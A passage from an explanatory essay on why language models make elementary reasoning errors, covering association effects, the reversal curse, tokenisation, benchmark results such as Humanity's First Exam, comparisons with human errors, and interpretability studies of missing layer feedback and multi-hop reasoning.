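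These pairs are strong evidence for association, because both members of a pair take the same steps and differ only in how familiar the material is. They do not show that models cannot solve the rare cases. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for an answer without a chain of thought, and they claim only that rare cases are harder. Later in 2024, they gave the tests to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Reasoning training had weakened the effect, but o1 was still more accurate in likely cases than in unlikely ones, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones.

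### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn an association in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", for example that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when given the person, but when asked who had composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

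The most direct explanation is the training objective. To learn "A is B", the network adjusts its weights so that A makes B more likely. Nothing in this adjustment makes A more likely after B, because the network only has to predict what comes next. The fact ends up attached to the network's representation of A, not B. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on text in reverse order as well as normal order greatly reduced the problem, which supports this explanation. For facts about real people, the training text is a second cause, because far more of it starts from a celebrity and mentions the parent than the other way round.

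The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights during training. When "A is B" appears in the conversation, a model can usually answer in both directions, because attention can link the question to the sentence from either end. The curse may therefore explain why a model fails to recall a fact it knows, but it cannot explain contradictions of a fact stated in the conversation.

### Letters and digits inside a token

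Some errors start with how text is split into tokens, before the network computes anything. A word like "barrier" may reach the network as a single token, whose vector does not list the letters. The network can then learn the spelling only from text that spells the word out. In a July 2024 post, *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of ChatGPT-4o counting two r's in "barrier", which has three. A model can get around this problem by first writing the letters as separate tokens.

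Karpathy's other example was models answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits these numbers at the decimal point, the network has to compare 11 with 9. Associations with software versions and numbered chapters, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, may add to the error. Tokenisation can also make longer numbers harder to add. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but keeps 567 whole, so to add the two, the network must treat 123 as 1,230 but 567 as 567.

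Tokens also help to explain why some models can handle new words but not scrambled ones. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, the accuracy of open-weight models such as Qwen3 fell to zero on some of the distorted texts, even though they could solve the problems in normal spelling. Scrambled spelling splits familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces, which breaks the associations the network has learned. People see letters when they read the same text, so this kind of error is weak evidence of how their reasoning differs from a model's.

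### Templates

Some of Sotala's examples suggest that a wording can bring in a whole pattern of behaviour, as well as an associated word or number. Sotala asked Claude how a child of two or three thinks, and then had it write a character of that age. Shown the scenes in a new chat, Claude judged the character to be between four and seven, depending on the scene. Yet it easily rewrote the story for a younger child. Sotala suspects that few stories portray a toddler's inner life accurately, and that the task of writing a new story therefore brought in the older kind of child that is more usual in fiction.

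Sotala compares these patterns to what another writer, Thane Ruthenis, calls templates. According to Ruthenis, people build a detailed model of the actual problem from the bottom up. They may start with something familiar, but they keep changing it until it fits. Language models work from the top down, picking the template that fits best and solving the template's problem with a few details changed. On this view, models improve by gaining more templates and matching them more closely to problems, and a long chain of thought gives a model more time to find a good match.

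This account is hard to test because Ruthenis accepts that the two methods ultimately converge on the same result. The best test is a problem with no close template. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, or 99 percent with new software connecting it to the puzzles, and outperformed people on 96 percent of the levels. The model kept compact notes on each environment, such as the lengths of its mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, counts these notes as such models but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

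A system that only fills in templates should not be able to investigate an unfamiliar environment, unless "template" covers something as general as "find out how the controls work". But a weaker version of the template explanation is still consistent with this ability. The model has to investigate an unfamiliar environment because no template obviously applies, whereas the car-wash question fits one almost perfectly. Models may therefore be most likely to get a problem wrong when it looks ordinary but is not.

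### A model that could solve only the hard puzzles

Outsiders cannot examine a commercial model's training data, so they are usually guessing when they attribute an error to a gap in that data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on only the 15 puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty space on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the space until they are in order.

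Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, each later token is the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. The language's 17 tokens are the 15 tiles, the gap and the full stop. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the transformer learned to predict the next token of these solutions.

The model reproduced the program's exact solution on 2,996 of 3,000 boards it had never seen, and found a different solution on two others. It could not have memorised the solutions, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. In both cases, the model gave its first wrong move a probability of more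 than 97 percent.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably none of the million training puzzles started that close. Accuracy was almost perfect at the difficulties common in training and collapsed on easier boards.

The model had often seen easy boards within solutions, since every solution passes through a nearly solved board just before it ends. In 2,998 of the tests, it finished correctly and wrote the full stop. But it had not seen a solved board in the first 16 tokens. The same arrangement of tiles led to the right output at the end of a solution and a wrong one at the beginning. The model had learned how solutions usually continue, rather than a rule that depends only on where the tiles are.

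This is unusually clean evidence for association. The network has no layer feedback when it solves hard boards either, and an 88-move solution requires much more state tracking than a one-move solution. If the missing feedback were the main obstacle, the long puzzles should fail first. The model was trained entirely by teacher forcing, which some researchers blame for failures of planning. But reinforcement learning on random boards might not have helped, since it would almost never have started from an easy one. A few easy boards in the training data probably would have. A tiny model trained on only one kind of text cannot show how often large models fail for this reason, and large models' training data has far fewer gaps of this simple kind.

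### Contradictions within a few lines

A strong habit can override even a result that the model has just worked out. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models the same 300 arithmetic problems in several formats. In one format, the choices were four wrong numbers and "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80 percent of these problems but made the right final choice on only 17 percent. So on at least 63 percent, it worked out the correct number but did not choose "Something else". Other models sometimes recalculated repeatedly to reach one of the listed numbers. In the tests that the models learned from, a listed number is probably the right choice much more often than "Something else". GPT-4o chose correctly 98 percent of the time.

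Association can explain some of the contradictions in long stories in the same way, such as when Claude gave a young character centuries of experience. It is also consistent with errors that come and go, like those on Humanity's First Exam. If the habitual answer and the correct one have similar probabilities, which one the model gives depends on the random draw.

Association does much less to explain Claude's seventh move in the sliding puzzle, in which Snake moves left to position 6 although it is already there. No familiar text makes that sentence likely. Even if Claude was filling in a template, that doesn't explain why it chose the wrong number after it had already written out the board. The Gemini model that replied "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70 is hard to explain for the same reason. Both replies are typical of a guessing game, so association explains why either might appear, but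 not why the first had so little influence on the second.

Tests that change the wording cannot show what happens inside the network in these cases. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) makes this point about the research on irrelevant clauses, which agrees on how models behave but has not located the failure. A model might misread the clause at the start, or represent it correctly and then fail to use that information. Either error would produce the same wrong total, but a path from later layers back to earlier ones could help only if a later layer had represented the clause correctly.

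Association is also a better explanation of why an error appears than of why it goes uncorrected. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini's solution described the five small fruits as kiwis and then left them out of the number of kiwis. A learned link between "but five of them" and subtraction is enough to explain why the solution subtracted five, but not why none of the later steps reversed it.

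## Do the newest models still make these errors, and do people make them too?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI's o1-mini, which subtracted the small kiwis, dates from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost a piece of the sliding puzzle, from early 2025. Newer models are still transformers, and an ordinary transformer has no layer feedback. If the newer models have stopped making these errors, the lack of layer feedback cannot have made the errors unavoidable. The human brain has many feedback connections, so an error that people also make is weak evidence that a model makes it because it lacks feedback.

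### Sixteen correct answers in a row

The most direct measurement is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them on pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share it solves in all k attempts. A model that gets a task right 80 percent of the time has a 99.8 percent chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, but only a 41 percent chance of solving it all four times.

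The main score applies the stricter measure to a whole family of questions, which differ in wording, objects or layout but share the same underlying logic. A model earns credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four on each of the four questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also mentions a standard of 16 right answers in a row. A model can therefore fail by changing its answer when a question is repeated or its surface details change. The models had no web search and could not run code, so they had no outside checks.

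The newest models still make elementary errors, but the best of them rarely do. On single attempts, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. On the 16-answer standard, they averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra led on both measures, with 97.8 and 92.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 percent.

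The gap between the two scores contains information about how the errors arise. Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, so that one wrong answer makes the next no more or less likely. It should then pass

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

of the families. The top five did far better than that. Now suppose that repeating a question never changes whether the model gets it right. A family then offers only four chances to go wrong, and the model should pass 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89 of them. The observed average is close to this second figure, so the wrong answers must bunch together on certain questions or families.

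Yet each of the top five models could solve every family when given four attempts, so they don't always get these questions wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra failed the equivalent of about ten families. If all its wrong answers fell in those ten, it got roughly 29 percent of its answers there wrong. It seems to be reliable on most of the test and inconsistent on a small part of it.

If every forward pass carried the same small risk of a slip, the errors would have been spread more evenly across questions. We should expect errors to bunch if a learned association competes with the correct answer on particular questions, though an image that is hard to read would have the same effect. Bunching also changes what the scores imply for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small errors compound over many steps, but how badly they compound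 depends on whether they bunch. If they do, many long tasks will contain no troublesome step and will succeed, while others will fail repeatedly.

### How DeepMind chose the questions

The test overrepresents questions that models get wrong, so accuracy on elementary questions in general is probably higher than 97 percent. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that had spread on social media, identified types of question from them, and wrote new questions of each type. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd next to the model's other abilities.

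A question could pass this filter even if every model nearly always got it right. If each of the five models had a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 64 percent chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts. The filter also used models from the spring of 2026, so DeepMind did not choose the questions to defeat GPT-6.2 Astra in particular.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent, and miscounting objects for 23 percent. Rojas notes that 58 percent of the questions (316 of 544) include an image, so visual errors are more common than the share of image questions alone would suggest. The other 27 percent of wrong answers are more relevant to reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors divided in the same way, it got at most about 1.4 percent of the text-only questions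 wrong.

More reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a longer chain of thought gives the model more passes through the token loop but cannot supply details the network failed to extract from the picture. In a text question, all the information is in tokens that the model can reread on every later pass. The visual errors are therefore a poor guide to whether a model's reasoning lacks feedback.

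### Trick questions

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Its makers designed it so that people with a high-school education would beat the best models. At first they did, scoring 83.7 percent against 41.7 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led a later leaderboard with 76.4 percent, and a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko recorded 81.9 percent for Claude Fable in June 2026. The newest scores, according to the website Tabbit, are 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra Pro. SimpleBench's makers have crossed out the claim on their front page that human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models.

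The human baseline is too rough to show that models are now ahead. Nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points in either direction, and differences between the nine people make it wider. The two leading models are within the human range. The people also got about one question in six wrong, even though the test was meant to show what people find easy.

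Testing Sotala's view requires newly invented tasks, so SimpleBench tests it only partly. The benchmark has been public since 2024, and developers have had time to train models on questions in the same style. This is less of a problem for Humanity's First Exam, because its questions date from 2026 and DeepMind has kept 432 of them private, but only its first results exist so far. The 18 models also include small, fast ones, so the range from 18.6 to 92.4 percent reflects differences in size as well as progress over time.

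### What happened to Sotala's forecast

Work in mathematics in 2026 has disproved Sotala's prediction of few novel results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems before its release and scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The recent advances that Kelly and colleagues list include progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

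Sotala had expected that whatever causes the simple errors would also prevent new discoveries. Models from the same family now both fail at simple tasks and solve new problems. Perhaps the simple errors were never a sign of a missing ability, or perhaps new mathematics does not require the missing ability.

The second possibility has some merit. Anyone trying to settle an open conjecture needs only one correct proof and can discard every failed attempt. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one proof, which a proof checker could then pick out. Discovery in mathematics therefore depends on something like pass@k, whereas Humanity's First Exam measures pass^k. A model can have a very high pass@k and still be unreliable when nobody checks its answers.

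But repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each one. A model that could not solve unfamiliar problems at all would still fail after 200 attempts. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models lack the ability altogether, but much less evidence against the weaker claim that they use it unreliably.

### How accurate are people?

Questions in Humanity's First Exam had to be easy for people. Each family has an original question and three others that DeepMind made from it. Faisal reports that four human raters tried each original, and that it stayed in the test only if at least three of the raters answered it correctly. Even after this selection, the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the five best models. Some of the shortfall is probably carelessness, which is common when people answer a long series of easy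 questions.

It would be hard to test people against the 16-answer standard because they remember their first answer and tend to repeat it, while a model starts each attempt afresh. A rater with 90.8 percent accuracy would have only a 21 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row if errors were independent, but human errors probably cluster too.

These averages do not show whether people make the same errors as models. Two people can both score 90 percent without missing any of the same questions. To compare the errors, researchers have to give people and models the same problems and look at what each gets wrong.

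### The soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people and language models often get the same simple question wrong. Some soup is on a table, someone called Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup is more likely to get warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove. Both people and models do well when the soup is on the stove. As in the car-wash question, a familiar sequence of events suggests an answer that a single detail rules out.

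Studdiford and Lupyan gave everyday problems of this sort to 142 people and 46 models. Each problem had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50 percent correct. People averaged 71 percent. The open-weight model gemma-4-31b did about as well, while GPT-5.2 reached 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 90 percent.

People were more accurate when the usual outcome was the right answer. In two categories of problem where an event had its normal effect, they were right 92 and 88 percent of the time. In the matching categories, where a small change to the text made that effect unlikely, they were right 79 and 70 percent of the time. Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People were right 64 percent of the time when such questions were about cities and other distant places, and 58 percent when they were about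 nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where they seldom use compass directions.

A second experiment makes inattention an unlikely explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and later repeated some of the questions that each had answered incorrectly. Participants tended to repeat the same error and even defended it. The correlation between the two attempts was 0.60, so their answers were fairly stable but far from fixed.

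Some of these answers may not be errors. A reader may assume that a story mentions the stove because it affects the soup, just as a reader of the kiwi problem may assume that the small kiwis matter. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which ending was more likely. If the assumption about the stove makes "warmer" a reasonable answer for people, the same is true for models.

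The resemblance between people and models weakens in the best models, which is a greater problem for the claim that they reason alike. Among the models tested, gemma-4-12b matched people most closely. Its accuracy across the different types of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, but it got only 61 percent of the problems right overall. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people, and the problems they missed were less like the ones people missed. The similarity is therefore clearest for errors that leading models have mostly stopped making, and it may not extend to the few they still make.

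Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause inside the models. They found some neurons, the individual units of the network, that responded to a problem's particular content and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing each group showed that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, too, do much of their everyday reasoning by matching patterns. The evidence about people is indirect, because nobody can disturb selected neurons in a participant's brain in this way, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

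Older evidence suggests that people also fail to apply rules they know. In a 2013 study by Lupyan, people who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right said that 798 was "less even" than 400. Claude's failure to use a search method it could name on request is therefore less foreign to human thinking than it first appears.

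### Wrong rules in ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a harder set of problems, allows a more detailed comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most frequent wrong answer was to make the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

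LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found a way to reconstruct such mistaken rules. They started with a short program for the correct rule and had a language model change a few lines. They kept the altered program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a particular person or model had given. Each program they kept is a possible version of the rule that solver followed. The method reproduced about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of each model's errors.

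The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort. The table's third column shows how much shorter the mistaken rules were when written as programs, after allowing for the method's own tendency to shorten them. The last column shows the share of errors in which the solver applied the right operation but based it on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. The human figures in these two columns cover a wider set of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

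| Solver | Answers correct (%) | Mistaken rules shorter by (%) | Wrong feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 11.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 |
| People | 59.9 | 13.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0 | 23.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0 | 29.3 | 42.6 |

People and models both oversimplified, and their most common mistake was the same. With less reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B settled on simpler rules. Some of the mistaken rules fitted only some of the examples. In the puzzles for which the correct program was written by hand, 41 percent of the human rules of this kind fitted the first example or examples on the screen, and only 17 percent fitted the last. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people look through the examples in order and stop once a rule seems good enough. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern at high effort,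 but the other configurations did not.

Here, people also leave available information unused. The example that contradicts the rule is on the screen, and the solver only needs to compare the two. People can fail to do this even though their brains have many feedback connections.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to tell human errors from model errors by the operations in the reconstructed rules. A classifier's score was the probability that, given a randomly chosen human error and model error from the same puzzle, it could tell which was the human's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 on all the model errors pooled, and 0.68 to 0.77 on errors from GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. On errors from the two configurations that were more accurate than people, they scored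 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

On the puzzles, stronger models made errors that looked more human, but on the everyday problems the strongest models resembled people less. These results are compatible because Studdiford and Lupyan compared which problems people and models got wrong, while the classifiers compared the form of the errors on puzzles that both got wrong.

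People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles in ARC. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. This may explain why the models' errors look so strange to us. A model may make an ordinary kind of mistake, such as settling on the first rule that fits, on a puzzle that people find easy. People make the same kind of mistake on other puzzles, where it attracts no notice.

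Models and people still make slightly different kinds of errors. The reconstructed rules included unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10 to 16 percent of model errors and about 5 percent of human errors. People left out a single drawing or recolouring step in about 12 percent of their errors, compared with 2 to 9 percent for the models.

The classifiers' failure does not prove that people and strong models make the same errors. The classifiers used simple counts of operations, and the comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model configuration had made errors. The errors that no altered program could reproduce may also be the ones that differ most. Most importantly, LeGris and colleagues filtered the human data to favour mistakes about the rule over mistakes in carrying it out. Losing a piece of a sliding puzzle is a mistake in carrying out a procedure,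 so the study provides little evidence about it.

### Losing track

The best evidence about people in that case is an anecdote. A reader of Sotala's post tried to solve the sliding puzzle in text alone, as the models had to, and kept making slips. One person's experience cannot give an error rate, but it shows one way the usual comparison is unfair. Someone with a real board cannot make Snake disappear by forgetting about it, because the piece stays on the table. A person working in text has to copy six names from one diagram to the next, and people make mistakes when copying.

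However, people usually need time and effort to copy a diagram, and they get tired, whereas a model doesn't tire and can attend to every square of the last board it wrote. When Claude wrote that Snake moves left to position 6, where Snake already was, that information was still available to it. It is hard to believe that many people would write that sentence with the board in front of them, or reply "lower" to 41 and soon afterwards "higher" to 70. But this is an intuition, and the people who answered 798 incorrectly are a reason to be careful with it. A fair test would give people the same text and no board, count their contradictions, and record how many they noticed themselves, since slips they correct along the way don't appear in the final answer.

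The evidence for a real difference between people and models is much stronger for images. On the visual exercises mentioned at the start, three people beat Claude Fable 5 by more than 90 points. The sample is very small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Visual errors are also the largest group in Humanity's First Exam. They are the clearest case of errors people would not make, and they probably occur before the model starts reasoning.

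Like models, people clearly let a familiar pattern override a detail. They also adopt rules that are too simple and stop checking too soon. These errors cannot show that a model lacks feedback, because people have feedback and still make them. Only contradictions between one written step and the next might still show a lack of feedback, and it is not known how often people contradict themselves this way.

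## Does the transformer lack a path from later layers back to earlier ones?

The transformer does literally lack a path from later layers back to earlier ones. A conclusion that first appears in a late layer cannot reach an earlier one unless the model outputs it as text. Mozer and colleagues argue that this is why language models lose track of changing situations. Unlike most claims about missing feedback, theirs leads to predictions about what happens inside the network, and researchers have tested some of these predictions.

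### How a state climbs the layers

Let s_t be what the model needs to know about a situation after t steps, such as which square each puzzle piece is on, and let x_t be the new information at step t. Keeping track then means computing

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t),

where f is the rule for updating the state. Suppose s_1 first appears in layer 5. At the next position, layer 5 reads only the output of layer 4, which does not contain s_1 yet. Layer 6 is the first that can combine s_1 with x_2, so s_2 appears in layer 6 at the earliest, s_3 in layer 7, and so on. In a network with 40 layers, s_36 reaches the top and there is no layer left to compute s_37.

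The problem arises well before the final layer. Once the state is in layer 20, the first 20 layers cannot use it at any later position, even if they contain the knowledge needed for the next step.

If the model writes the state down, the state enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the argument applies only to what a model works out but does not write. Mozer and colleagues accept that a chain of thought gets around the limit, but consider it a wasteful way to make inferences that people make automatically. A reader of a novel, for example, doesn't need constant reminders of how two characters are related.

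### The river bank and the cash machine

Their main example is Fred, who drove to the bank with his fishing pole. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted that he would find a cash machine there. On their account, the vector for "bank" starts out as a mixture of both meanings. Attention adds information about the fishing pole, and in their diagram the vector comes to represent a river bank at the sixth layer. When the model processes the question about the cash machine, its first five layers have access only to the ambiguous version. The association between banks and cash machines therefore takes effect first, and the network may reach an answer before the right meaning is available.

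Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, compare this to a race condition, a software fault in which two processes run in parallel and the result is wrong if they finish in the wrong order. They tested the idea on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. A typical prompt mentions a fishing rod and a bank, then asks whether the bank is a geographical feature, and a second version asks whether it is a financial institution. The model scored only if it answered both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. It did almost perfectly on the plain prompts, but when the researchers added three unrelated sentences, its score on ambiguous words fell to 50 percent.

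A race requires a deadline, and Lepori and colleagues found one about halfway up the network, near layer 20. By that layer, the vector at the end of the question already differed between runs that ended in right answers and runs that ended in wrong ones. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing rod reduced accuracy when it was done in the first half of the layers, but had no effect in later layers.

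The right meaning also has to appear late in the network. To find which meaning a word's vector carried at each layer, the researchers copied the vector into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. In one prompt, "spring" meant a source of water. The model described the vector from the bottom of the network as a software package, the one from layer 6 as the season and the one from layer 8 as a natural source of water. Adding unrelated sentences made the right meaning appear at a later layer.

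Lepori and colleagues then supplied the missing connection artificially, with a technique called back-patching. They recorded the word's vector in a later layer, ran the same prompt again and put the recorded vector in an earlier layer. This raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Accuracy rose about as much when they held the copied vector fixed until the layer it came from, so that it received no extra processing. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the word's meaning available earlier, not from more computation. Adding random noise to the vector helped only slightly.

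The 30-point gain is optimistic because Lepori and colleagues counted a question as a success if any combination of layers worked for it. No single combination came close to this gain across all questions, and copying late vectors into the earliest layers often made the answers worse. The noise in the control was only 1 or 5 percent of the vector's size, probably a much smaller disturbance than replacing the whole vector, so luck may explain more of the gain than the control suggests. In some failures, the right meaning never appeared in any layer they examined, so a feedback path would have had nothing useful to carry back.

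Fred's conversation fits the theory less well than these tests do. The model had already written "river bank" in its reply before the user asked about the cash machine, so those words were part of its input and even the first layer had access to them. The token loop had returned the same conclusion that layer feedback would have, and the model still didn't use it.

### Two facts in one pass

Questions that combine two facts allow a more direct test, because each step has its own answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model needs to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, here Lennon, the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions to study six open-weight models. They removed questions that a model could answer without one of the parts, for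 example by replying "Yoko Ono" when asked only for the spouse of *Imagine*.

They could decode the bridge entity from the vector at the end of the first hop in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the question. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Four of the six models showed such a delay, though it was tiny in one of them. In the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

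A delay could matter because a transformer stores its facts in the weights of particular layers. If the layers that link Lennon to his wife come before the one where a representation of Lennon appears, the model cannot combine the two facts, even though its weights store both. Back-patching copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between can process it. Biran and colleagues tried it on questions where the model got each fact right separately but the combination wrong. The table gives the percentage of these errors that back-patching corrected when they copied a vector at the end of the first hop or at the end of the question.

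| Model | Layers | End of first hop | End of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63 | 62 |

This is the best evidence that a missing path can cause errors, since the only change was where in the network the information was available. But here too, a question counted as a success if just one combination of layers worked. A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a permanent connection would have to work without anyone choosing the best pair for each question. Lucky successes should be rarer than in the yes-or-no test, because the model had to produce a particular name. Biran and colleagues say that their method isn't practical in its current form and that a chain of thought would improve answers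 far more.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops and dispute that models work through the hops in order. In Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer to a four-hop question at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. If each hop depended on the one before, the final answer could not come first. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. Back-patching would then work by strengthening a weak recollection rather than by putting the steps in the right order. However, they found no such reversal for two-hop questions, so Biran and colleagues' explanation, which was meant to cover those questions, remains possible.

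### A missing path, or missing practice?

A model could also fail because its later layers never learned to use the second fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used some of them. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training, but failed if it had seen that fact only by itself, even though its lower layers had found the bridge entity.

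The model failed on these questions because its upper layers had not learned to look up a fact from a bridge entity. When a question involves a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers just convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved performance on the failed questions without adding a path back to earlier layers. Running the same layers twice also helped, because the second run could use the facts stored in the lower layers. So a path back is one remedy, but the network could also have learned to answer these questions without one.

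Other experiments suggest that training matters more than the number of layers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2024 study, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts. They could not combine two of these facts, but could sometimes combine one with a fact they knew from ordinary training, even though both tasks require the same two hops through the same network. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that both a standard transformer and one that ran its layers repeatedly answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop example.

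Models can fail even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences, which give three people's birth years, say that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and ask for a birth year. The model has to follow one link and read off one year. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of other text. A model this size should have enough layers for two steps, so it probably had not learned to combine them.

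### Newer models without written steps

If the lack of feedback from later layers to earlier ones made two-hop questions impossible, scores on them should not rise while the basic design stays the same. A test of this has to allow for the possibility that a model saw the beginning and end of a chain together in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions where this might have happened. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tried to avoid the problem with unlikely combinations, such as asking who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. The models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and the table gives the percentage they got right.

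| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

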